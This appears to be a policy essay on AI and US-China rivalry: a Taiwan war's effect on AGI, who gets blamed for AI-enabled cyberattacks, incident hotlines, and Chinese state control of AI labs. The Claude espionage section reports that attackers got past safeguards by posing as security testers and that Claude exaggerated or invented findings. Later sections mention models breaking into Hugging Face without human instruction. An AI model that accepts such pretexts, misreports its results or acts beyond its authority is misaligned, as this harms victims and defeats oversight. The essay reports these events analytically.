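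Meanwhile, labs would lose private funding. In 2026, spending on AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year and using up most of the operating profits of the biggest spenders. Those companies would have less to spend if the American economy lost 6.6 percent of its output, and investors would hesitate to fund data centers that could not get chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would be more exposed than Google because they rent most of their computing power, while Google owns its chips. A government contract could become their safest way to keep both their income and their place in the queue for chips.

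The American rubber shortage of the Second World War suggests how far government intervention could go. Japan's conquest of Southeast Asia in early 1942 cut off about 90 percent of the US supply of natural rubber. The US government rationed tires, then paid for dozens of synthetic rubber plants, which it owned and hired rubber, oil and chemical companies to run. By 1945 the plants were making more than 700,000 tons a year. The government sold most of the plants to private companies in 1955.

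In that case the state took ownership of the scarce input, while tire makers stayed private. A Taiwan war might similarly lead the US government to own chip and packaging plants long before it owned an AI lab, especially since it already holds a stake in Intel. Officials could still steer the labs' research by deciding which of them got chips. If they gave chips only for work toward AGI on the government's terms, they would have a state AGI program even though the labs remained private.

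### Would war speed up AGI or delay it?

War could speed up AGI if the government gathered scattered chips into one project. A third of the chips that the five largest owners held at the end of 2025 would come to almost 4 million H100 equivalents, more than twice the computing power of OpenAI, the leading lab, which had about 1.7 million at the time. A national project could start with those chips without waiting for deliveries from Taiwan.

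This gain would come only once, however. If the project kept the same share of a national stock that grew 1.4-fold a year, it would have about three times OpenAI's starting compute after one year and about four and a half times after two. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace it would have reached 16 times its starting level in two years. The project's figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the military takes nothing for other work and that engineers can easily combine different companies' chips, spread over many sites, for one training run.

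The outcome therefore depends on how close developers already are to AGI. If the leading labs needed only two or three times their current compute to build it, a national project might get there sooner than any company would have in peacetime. If they needed ten times as much, war would probably delay them by years. Better methods could make up some of the loss, because researchers can keep improving models on a fixed supply of chips, but testing those methods also requires chips.

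The second claim is stronger for the United States, where a long war would probably delay AGI and increase state control at the same time. A quarantine that frightened Washington without stopping chip exports could instead speed up AGI development, because companies would rush to buy chips while they could, and Congress might pay for more factories and data centers, much as it paid for missiles after Sputnik.

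Losing TSMC would hurt China less because it gets less from the company. US export controls keep TSMC from making its leading chips for China's largest technology companies. Those companies rely on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, whose best stable process is one to two generations behind, according to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026). But Chinese development would probably slow as well. War would end China's purchases of Nvidia chips and its access to rented ones abroad, and SMIC would struggle to replace the foreign equipment it depends on.

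The United States would keep its larger stock of working chips, but its lead would grow more slowly. That could make American officials more anxious even while the country remained ahead. The Chinese government already influences who gets chips, so it would need fewer new powers to decide what its labs worked on.

### Could an AI lead cause the crisis?

Competition over AI could also lead to a conflict over Taiwan. Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that China would have reason to attack an American AI project it feared, and a blockade of Taiwan would be another way to slow one down. It would disrupt the chip supply the United States most depends on, while China would lose relatively little advanced computing power of its own. An American government that trusted its AI weapons might also take more risks over Taiwan, which would give Beijing another reason to act early.

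Japan attacked the United States in 1941 as its own position was worsening. That summer Washington froze Japanese assets, which in practice cut off American oil, about 80 percent of Japan's supply. Japan's leaders saw their reserves shrinking and decided that they would be weaker the longer they waited. American limits on chip exports could put similar pressure on China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new controls of November among the strains on relations with Beijing.

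One important weakness of the comparison is that Japan expected to capture oil fields in the Dutch East Indies, whereas China could not expect to capture working chip factories. An attack on Taiwan would deprive the United States of chips without giving China many more. China's navy also does not need the newest AI chips to operate.

Timing also weakens the argument. A blockade would do little to stop an American project that was a few months from AGI, because American data centers would keep running. It might even persuade Washington to gather the country's chips into one program. If AGI were ten years away, the United States would have time to build chip factories outside Taiwan. A blockade meant to win the AI race makes sense only if Chinese leaders expect AGI between those two points and are confident enough in that forecast to accept an enormous loss at home.

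There is also little sign that AI is driving Chinese policy on Taiwan. Beijing claimed the island long before anyone made advanced chips there, and its leaders treat unification as a matter of national legitimacy. In Shenzhen, Xi described AI as an area for cooperation and Taiwan as the danger. An AI lead is therefore more likely to affect when China acts than whether it wants the island. A lead could also deter an attack if it made Taiwan easier to defend.

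As the chip factories in Arizona open, a blockade of Taiwan would do less damage to American AI, which gives Beijing less reason to impose one for that purpose. But some Taiwanese fear that the United States would also have less reason to defend them. If Chinese leaders came to believe this too, moving chip production to Arizona could make a war over Taiwan more likely, while reducing the harm it would do to AI development.

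## Does it matter whether a foreign rival or the technology is blamed?

A blockade of Taiwan would leave little doubt about who ordered it, but after an AI-enabled attack, officials might have to work out who launched it and how much responsibility the model's maker shared. Securitization theory suggests that blaming a foreign rival favors faster AI development, while blaming the technology favors limits on it. Blaming a rival for an attack could also lead to retaliation, and blaming the model's maker could lead officials to make it pay for the damage or withdraw the model.

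### How do investigators decide who did it?

Attribution means judging who or what caused an incident and, often, announcing that judgment. As Rid and Buchanan (2014) explain in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, technical staff first study log files and malicious code to learn how the intruders got in. Analysts combine those findings with intelligence and knowledge of regional politics to work out what the attackers wanted and what resources they had. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Each step relies more on judgment than the last, so investigators can be nearly certain how a break-in worked and still be unsure who ordered it.

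The resources an attack required sometimes narrow the list of suspects. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. Its makers must have tested it on the same type of centrifuge, which few governments and no criminal gangs were likely to have.

Rid and Buchanan conclude that "attribution is what states make of it". Governments investigate harder when the damage is greater, and they decide when the evidence is good enough to act on and how much of it to publish. In October 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta described an attack that had disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, then mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later without directly accusing it. In May 2014, the Justice Department went further and indicted five Chinese military officers by name.

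Publishing evidence can expose an intelligence agency's sources, but it lets outside experts check the claim and helps other possible victims protect themselves. A government with no good way to punish the attacker may prefer to say nothing, since an accusation without consequences can make it look weak.

### What changes when a model does much of the work?

Investigators often recognize hackers by their habits, such as reusing tools or repeating mistakes. If a model writes the code and carries out most of the steps, investigators may learn more about the model than about the people using it.

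The developer of a closed model can partly make up for this by searching its records, but the developer of an open-weight model has no records to search when attackers run the model on their own computers. Lee (2026) adds in *Dark models* that Chinese developers do not report criminal use of their products.

An attack on Taiwan in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to assign blame. Over four days, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. According to Lee, the Israeli security firm Dream studied the attackers' tool but could not determine which model it used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack by AI agents but did not say where it came from.

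Even when investigators can identify the model used in an attack, the country where it was developed is weak evidence of the attacker's nationality. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and hackers working for China have reportedly used an American one.

### The espionage campaign that used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organizations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but only a handful of the attempts succeeded.

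Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. The hackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the victims and the authorities, and took ten days to map the full operation.

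Outside experts doubted parts of this account. Anthropic published no technical traces, such as network addresses or samples of malicious code, which security firms usually release so that others can look for the same intruders. It expressed "high confidence" that the group worked for the Chinese state, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), but did not explain why. It also corrected its description of the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Dan Tentler, a security executive, found it hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. China's embassy in Washington denied that China was involved.

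These objections weaken the claim about China and the exact percentage more than they weaken the claim that someone used Claude for the break-ins. Anthropic could see the accounts and requests directly, but it had to infer who was behind them.

American politicians drew different lessons depending on what they blamed. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, warned that AI would destroy the country unless Congress immediately made regulating it a priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating him. The Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee stressed that a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system, and asked Anthropic's chief executive to testify. Anthropic argued that it should keep developing the abilities attackers used because defenders needed them too.

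The speeches therefore fit the hypothesis fairly well, but the government's actions did not. Within a month of Anthropic's announcement, Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell more powerful chips to China and had signed an order to discourage states from regulating AI. The administration does not appear to have imposed sanctions over the campaign. This attack was espionage with few known victims, and blame may matter more after one that does serious damage.

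### Four kinds of attack

The table compares four combinations of attacker and model. The responses in the last column are inferences from how officials have treated similar events, because none of these attacks has yet caused a disaster.

| Attack | Nearest real event | Response it would support |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state uses an American model | The 2025 campaign that used Claude | Sanctions, and limits on who can use American models |
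| A foreign state uses its own country's model | Chinese groups' use of DeepSeek in 2026 | Sanctions, tighter chip controls and faster American development |
| Criminals use a Chinese open-weight model | No major case, but growing concern in Congress | Limits on Chinese models and support for American open ones |
| A model attacks without human instructions | OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 | Audits, liability or a halt to the developer's testing |

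If a foreign state used an American model in an attack, officials could blame both the state and the developer, and could respond to both by blocking foreign users from the model. Trump's January 2021 order on verifying the identities of cloud companies' foreign customers is a close precedent. A similar check on AI users would give the government more control over developers without slowing their research much.

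Acceleration gets the most support when a foreign state attacks with its own country's model, because American officials cannot withdraw a Chinese model and would see little point in holding back their own. In August 2026, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks after handing some of the work to DeepSeek and other open models, Lee writes. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

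Retaliation has been more routine. Two days after TeamT5's findings became public, the Justice Department seized internet domains belonging to Chinese contractors who had been hacking American targets since 2018, mostly with human-built tools. The seizure was standard law enforcement and would probably have happened without the news about DeepSeek.

If criminals used a Chinese open-weight model in an attack, Beijing could truthfully say that it had not ordered the attack, but American lawmakers might still blame China for the model. In a joint report with the House China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models to telecom equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread through American networks before Congress paid billions of dollars to remove it. The report's first group of recommendations calls for an American alternative. The committees were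 mainly worried about companies' dependence on the models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash were among their examples. After such an attack, the same lawmakers would probably want to replace Chinese models before they considered restricting open models in general.

A crime of this kind could also lead to tighter limits on American models. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six Chinese developers of copying American models' abilities on a large scale, "likely with Chinese government awareness". If officials believed the criminals' model got its abilities from Claude or GPT, they might require American companies to check their customers more carefully.

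A ban on Chinese models would also take useful tools away from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate and contain the break-in by OpenAI's models, according to ChinaTechNews' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026).

When a model attacks without human instructions, there is no enemy to punish, so blame falls on the developer. This is why the break-ins of summer 2026 led to audits and proposals for a power to suspend testing.

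The four cases also show that officials tend to act against whoever they have authority over. They can order Anthropic to withdraw a model within hours, as they did in June 2026, but they can't do the same to DeepSeek. An American developer could therefore face the toughest restrictions even when a foreign government carried out the attack.

### Does blame change what the public wants?

Researchers do not appear to have tested the hypothesis directly by telling some people that a foreign state caused an AI attack and others that a model had malfunctioned. The closest evidence comes from studies of cyberattacks and terrorism. Doubt about the attacker's identity lowered support for retaliation in the Georgia Tech experiment, and anger raised support in the experiment by Shandler and colleagues. People would probably be angrier at an enemy than at a company whose test had gone wrong, though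 this is an inference.

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar tested the effect of blame more directly in experiments on American television news in the 1980s. Viewers who saw reports about particular acts of terrorism tended to blame the terrorists, while those who saw reports about the background to terrorism were more likely to blame social and political conditions. People who blamed individuals supported punishment more strongly. By the same logic, news coverage of the hackers might build support for retaliation, and coverage of how easily they fooled the model might build support for regulation.

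### The danger of blaming the wrong country

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible airstrikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the FBI traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and an Israeli who had helped them. Some people were also quick to suspect Iraq after the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2018, Russian military hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with a program that contained false clues pointing to North Korea.

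Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation, and that attribution gets worse when investigators have less time. AI could leave investigators further behind events. Anthropic needed ten days to map the 2025 campaign, even though it had the hackers' requests in its records, and an attack by many agents could do its damage in hours. Attackers could also choose a Chinese model so that suspicion would fall on China.

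Companies have their own reasons to accuse a foreign government. If a developer can say that skilled spies fooled its model, it may avoid questions about why its safeguards failed. Anthropic may still have been right about China, but officials should want to see the evidence before acting on such a claim.

The safest early measures are those that make sense whoever was responsible, such as repairing the flaw or temporarily suspending access to a model. The government lifted its controls on Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but it could not undo a missile strike. A crash program can also be hard to stop after the original fear proves false, as the Manhattan Project shows.

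### What have the United States and China agreed?

A quick message between Washington and Beijing could help prevent such a mistake. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during a test, for example, Washington would want to explain the accident before Chinese leaders decided it was an attack. They might be inclined to suspect one. In September 2026, China's minister of state security named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to critical infrastructure, though he did not claim anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

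*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) proposed a direct line for such cases soon after American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. The governments then held no official AI talks for more than two years, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to restart them in May 2026.

In September the US and China established a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

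By mid-November, public statements still did not cover who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

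Bessent said afterward that the leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This goes further than the understanding President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent did not describe any way to check whether either side was keeping the promise.

A hotline between the United States and China works only if both sides answer it. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings with a narrow scope, modeled partly on the two countries' talks about safety at sea. China canceled a round of those talks in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, its defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A veteran American diplomat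 writing in ChinaTalk recalls that earlier talks on AI turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated disputes.

Even if the two governments spoke by phone, a denial would prove little, because a government that had ordered the attack would deny it too. The denial would be more convincing with evidence, such as a developer's records of a test that had gone wrong. Officials would need to agree in advance on what to share, since those records could also reveal how an American lab tests its most capable models.

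## How might a crisis lead Beijing to put its AI labs under direct control?

If Beijing did not believe an American denial, it might decide to make its AI labs work directly for the state. It could act faster than Washington because it already influences which models Chinese companies release, which chips they use and where their leading researchers travel. But that influence also gives it less need to take the labs over.

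### How does the state steer its labs?

Since August 2023, companies have had to register most public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and pass a security assessment. Much of the assessment concerns politics. Under technical guidance from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it is not supposed to answer. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so officials have control over release but little over training.

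The Communist Party has its own channel into private companies through party branches. Chinese law requires companies to let party members form a branch, and large technology companies generally have one. A branch can pass on party instructions and report back on the company, although founders usually still make the technical decisions.

The state also shapes the supply of computing power. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the policy with an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". A national program launched in 2022 has built clusters of data centers in western provinces, where land and electricity are cheap. Officials use purchasing rules and informal guidance to move state-linked data centers from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's and other Chinese ones. This makes China less dependent on the United States but may slow its labs for now, because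 imported chips are still better for the most advanced work. According to The Cairo Review, the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also provides for "national monitoring and dispatch". In a crisis, such a system could help officials locate chips and decide who uses them.

Chinese officials used their control over data to investigate DeepSeek and Moonshot in September 2026, after Anthropic published a 154-page report on Chinese companies' use of its models. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the Cyberspace Administration was investigating whether the two companies had sent sensitive user data to Claude. Its staff visited both companies' offices and questioned executives, according to *媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Officials feared that data from China's military, police and businesses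 had reached an American company. The investigation did not focus on Alibaba, although Stan's *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (2026) describes its alleged campaign as larger.

China has also tightened limits on travel. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad. China had long applied such limits to nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, as 吳 (2026) notes in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. By late September, some AI executives' spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*, another summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The limits are not a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families they cover.

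New State Council rules that took effect on September 15 let officials stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken technology export rules and may endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Analysts quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) consider that phrase vague. Officials were concerned partly because of Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI startup founded in China. Beijing eventually made Meta undo the deal, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

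### How much of DeepSeek and Moonshot does the state own?

State money is widespread in Chinese technology. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the capital committed to China's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to figures cited in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026).

DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan, or about $16 billion, in its second funding round in October 2026. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* named powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. They supplied about 27 percent of the money, up from 2 percent in the first round, according to a Chinese summary of that report, Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Company registration records confirm that the investors included the state-owned telecom companies China Mobile and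 China Telecom and an entity under the state-controlled broker Citic Securities (Yicai Global, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, 2026). The records show that the round's investment vehicle holds 17.3 percent of DeepSeek, so the state's share of that round is roughly 5 percent of the company.

A five percent stake would not normally bring control, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, took care to keep control himself. In the first round, investors had to put their money into an entity he holds and give up their votes. Only the national AI investment fund was exempt. It put in 1 billion yuan in each round, a tiny amount for a company worth more than 600 billion yuan, but the exemption suggests that Liang could not treat the state like other shareholders.

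The evidence for Moonshot is weaker. *月之暗面Kimi完成35亿美元F轮融资 Pre IPO轮已提前开启* (李, 2026) reports that the company raised more than $3.5 billion in July at a $35 billion valuation, but names no state investor. A social media post by the newspaper Huaxia Times, republished as Sina's *全明星股东阵营！国家队集中入股，Kimi目标估值飙升至超3300亿* (2026), says one fund holds 11.76 percent of Moonshot. China's national social security fund and a company owned by the city of Shenzhen together supplied about half of that fund's money. If the post is right, they indirectly hold about 6 percent of Moonshot, but investors in such funds normally leave decisions to the fund's manager.

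### The whole-nation system

China has a tradition of state intervention that goes much further than buying small stakes in companies. Under the "whole-nation system", the central government chooses a goal and orders ministries, provinces, universities and companies to put people and money into it. In 2019 the party called for a new version, suited to a market economy, to develop technologies whose supply foreign countries could cut off. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to use it for AI.

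The model for this kind of mobilization is China's "Two Bombs, One Satellite" program. Mao Zedong decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, after American leaders hinted that they might use theirs in Korea and during a crisis over islands held by Taiwan. The Soviet Union helped at first, but in 1959 it refused to supply a sample bomb, and the next year it withdrew its experts. Some Chinese leaders wanted to slow the program because of a famine, but Mao kept it going. In November 1962 the party created a special commission under Premier Zhou Enlai that could give orders across the government. China tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, then launched a satellite in April 1970.

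Central control helped because the work needed uranium mines, chemical plants, railroads and test sites that no single ministry ran. A crash program in AI would also need chips, electricity and data from many owners.

But the bomb program had advantages that an AI program would lack. The scientists already worked for the state, and no competitor could hire them away. They also knew that an atomic bomb was possible, whereas nobody has yet built AGI. Even with these advantages, political control did harm. In 1968, during the Cultural Revolution, a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, one of the country's leading rocket engineers.

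A more recent national effort, in chipmaking, has had mixed results. The government created a large investment fund for the industry in 2014. Chinese manufacturers have advanced, but they remain behind TSMC, partly because US export controls keep them from buying the best machines. In 2022 investigators looking into suspected corruption detained several people who had run the fund or managed its money.

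### The crackdown of 2020 and 2021

Beijing has also shown it can make private technology companies obey without taking them over. In October 2020, Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticized China's financial regulators in a speech. Days later, officials halted a stock market listing that was set to raise more than $34 billion for Ant Group, a payments company he controlled. In April 2021, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion.

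That summer, the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York despite regulators' concerns about its data. Within days, the Cyberspace Administration opened a security review and ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The company left the New York exchange a year later. The state also took a 1 percent stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021, along with one of its three board seats. Like the American golden share in US Steel, the stake gave officials influence out of proportion to their investment.

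The companies stayed in private hands, but leading Chinese technology shares lost more than $1 trillion in value. The crackdown was probably one reason that Western and private Chinese investors pulled back, leaving state funds to supply more of the investment. By February 2025, Xi was trying to reassure private business, and he invited both Ma and DeepSeek's Liang to a meeting in Beijing.

An AI lab that resisted the government could expect similar treatment. Officials would probably summon the founder, open an investigation or block a stock listing before they considered taking ownership of the lab. Moonshot is exposed to such pressure because in July it was preparing to list in Hong Kong.

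### What could push Beijing further?

The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing would consider harder measures. It predicts that officials would start with steps such as tighter licensing, mandatory access to models and control over who gets computing power. The table matches such steps to each condition. These matches and the effects on pace are inferences, because Beijing has not yet faced most of these conditions.

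| Condition | Likely first measures | Effect on frontier work |
|---|---|---|
| A lab the state depends on resists guidance | Direct instructions, a stronger party role in management, mandatory access to models | Slower at that lab |
| A serious safety or political incident | Tighter licensing, suspended services, limits on open-weight releases | Slower |
| A Taiwan war, or sanctions that cut off chips | State allocation of computing power | Faster for chosen projects, slower overall |
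| An American lab makes a dangerous leap in capability | Shared chips, partnerships with state companies and national labs | Probably faster at first |
| Labs rely on foreign computing power or money that Beijing cannot control | Limits on foreign cloud services and investors, a move to Chinese data centers | Slower until Chinese chips improve |

A Chinese lab would be unlikely to refuse the military in public, as Anthropic did. It might instead delay a project or say its engineers were busy. Officials could respond by placing their own people in the company, which would bring Beijing closer to directing its work. The lab's research could suffer if managers spent more time satisfying officials, but its competitors might be unaffected.

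A political incident could provoke Beijing as much as a safety failure. In 2017 Tencent withdrew two simple chatbots after their replies criticized the Communist Party or expressed a wish to move to the United States. A frontier model that helped people organize protests would alarm officials far more. If the model was open-weight, they might stop Chinese companies from releasing more open-weight models, which are one of the main ways those companies win users abroad.

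A war over Taiwan would reduce China's chip imports, and officials would have to choose between military work, ordinary businesses and training new models. They could speed up one project by giving it other companies' chips, but China as a whole would have less computing power for research than it would have had in peacetime.

The Cairo Review considers an American leap in capability perhaps the most important condition for Beijing to take direct control of its labs, as long as China still depended on private companies whose interests differed from the state's. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 was a mild test of this, and it did not lead Beijing to merge its labs. State investment in DeepSeek rose sharply six months later, but Mythos may not be the reason. According to Eastmoney, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partly because Nvidia's chips were becoming more expensive.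 The first travel limits on AI staff came in early 2026, before the Mythos announcement, according to Bloomberg's sources.

Beijing has already had a warning about losing control of computing power. Washington accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips in Thailand, and the data investigation in September concerned requests that Chinese companies had allegedly sent to an American model. Beijing responded to those alleged requests by questioning executives, at least at first. The US rule of November 2026 against renting chips to Chinese companies abroad may now increase Beijing's control, because a lab that can't train in Thailand or Malaysia will depend more on data centers in China, where officials can influence who gets access.

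### Could Beijing merge its labs quickly?

In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, Xi begins to nationalize Chinese AI research in mid-2026. Companies share their discoveries, most new chips go to a secure site beside a nuclear power plant, and the best researchers gradually join one group. No such merger had become public by December 2026, although the government could have started one in secret.

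Chinese law would put few obstacles in the way of a state takeover. A company could not expect a court to stop the government, as the US Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952. Under the new five-year plan, party bodies are to take "extraordinary measures" to make China more self-reliant in technology. China also has more to gain than the United States from pooling its labs' chips, because it has fewer of them. If five labs owned equal numbers of chips, a merged project could in principle train a model with five times the computing power of any one lab.

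In practice the gain would be smaller. Chinese labs use a mix of Nvidia, Huawei and other chips, and Huawei's chips need different software from Nvidia's, so engineers could not easily combine them all in one training run. The labs would also need some chips to serve existing customers.

In *Forged in a Knife Fight*, Lin (2026) doubts that Beijing controls China's AI industry as much as Americans assume. China had about 5,100 AI companies in 2025, and they compete fiercely. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent, and its largest rivals followed within days. Companies also spend heavily to hire one another's researchers. More than 30 provincial governments support their own favored AI companies, sometimes against Beijing's priorities. Merging the labs would therefore upset local officials as well as founders and investors.

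Officials could also cite this competition as a reason to merge the labs. Price wars leave companies with less money for research, and one project may seem more efficient than several labs repeating the same expensive experiments. But the industry finds good ideas partly through this duplication. DeepSeek was not an obvious choice to lead China's AI effort before its models succeeded, and a planner in 2023 might well have given DeepSeek's chips to a larger company.

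The Cairo Review's main argument against seizure is that a lab could lose its best researchers and slow down even if it received more computing power. Travel limits can keep engineers in China but cannot make them work as hard for a state project as they did for a startup. The limits may even encourage ambitious students to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Bloomberg's report on the limits raised a similar concern, according to InternetUA.

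Beijing could probably take control of chips, foreign travel and access to models within weeks, because it already has many of the necessary powers. Merging the research teams would be slower and riskier. Steering the labs would serve Chinese leaders better than taking them over if they thought they had years to catch up. But they might accept the damage a takeover would do to the industry if they believed that an American lab was months from a decisive advantage.

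Beijing could create a state AGI program without nationalizing labs such as DeepSeek or Moonshot, or choosing just one of them. It could assign parts of a single research plan to several private companies, supply the chips and set the deadlines.

### How did China react to American measures in 2026?

Chinese officials publicly criticized the United States while tightening control at home. In September, the day after American agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying US models, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that China's progress came from its own efforts and open cooperation. She asked Washington to stop making false accusations, Sputnik reported. News of the Cyberspace Administration's investigation emerged within two weeks, so officials were taking at least part of an American company's complaint seriously.

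The state security minister's warning about American models that month is compatible with Xi's offer of cooperation in November, since a government can want rules for a technology it fears. But the two statements make it hard for outsiders to tell whether fear of the technology or interest in cooperation has more influence on policy.

According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts took Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that Washington would not let a company's values override national security once frontier AI became strategically important. They drew the same conclusion from reports that Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency. The essay predicts that Beijing will see the June shutdown of Fable 5 similarly, as a sign that American labs belong to a security system that includes cloud companies and intelligence agencies.

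The American system was too divided to fit this interpretation. Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court and won one of its two cases. A government preparing a secret weapon would also have had little reason to let Anthropic resume public sales of Fable 5 within weeks.

### How might each side misread the other?

Each government can mistake the other's controls for preparations for war. DeepSeek's researchers need permission to travel, perhaps simply because Beijing does not want American companies to hire its best engineers. If American officials learn of this rule, they may compare the researchers to nuclear scientists and conclude that DeepSeek is a weapons lab. They may also see state telecom companies' investment in DeepSeek as a military project, though these companies have an obvious commercial interest in AI.

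Chinese officials face the same problem with American measures. Early access to new models may help the US government protect hospitals and banks, but it could also help the government attack Chinese networks. After the NSA persuaded American labs to pause research on breaking encryption, Beijing might suspect that the agency had taken over the work. The NSA could deny this, but it could not easily prove its denial without revealing secrets.

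Beijing and Washington each have real evidence that the other's AI labs have military ties, which makes it easy to exaggerate how far those ties go. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos to study Chinese networks. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and Chinese law requires companies to assist intelligence work. However, the Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in their country's military industry.

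One government's precautions could create the threat the other fears. Suppose Washington moved a powerful model into a classified facility to protect it from spies. Chinese leaders might think an American breakthrough was near and order their labs to pool their chips. American intelligence would then see signs of a Chinese crash program, which would strengthen the case for an American one.

Americans can currently download Chinese companies' open-weight models and test their capabilities, which gives Washington some protection against this mistake. A centralized Chinese program would probably publish much less. American officials would then have to rely on secret intelligence, which misled them about Soviet missiles in 1960.
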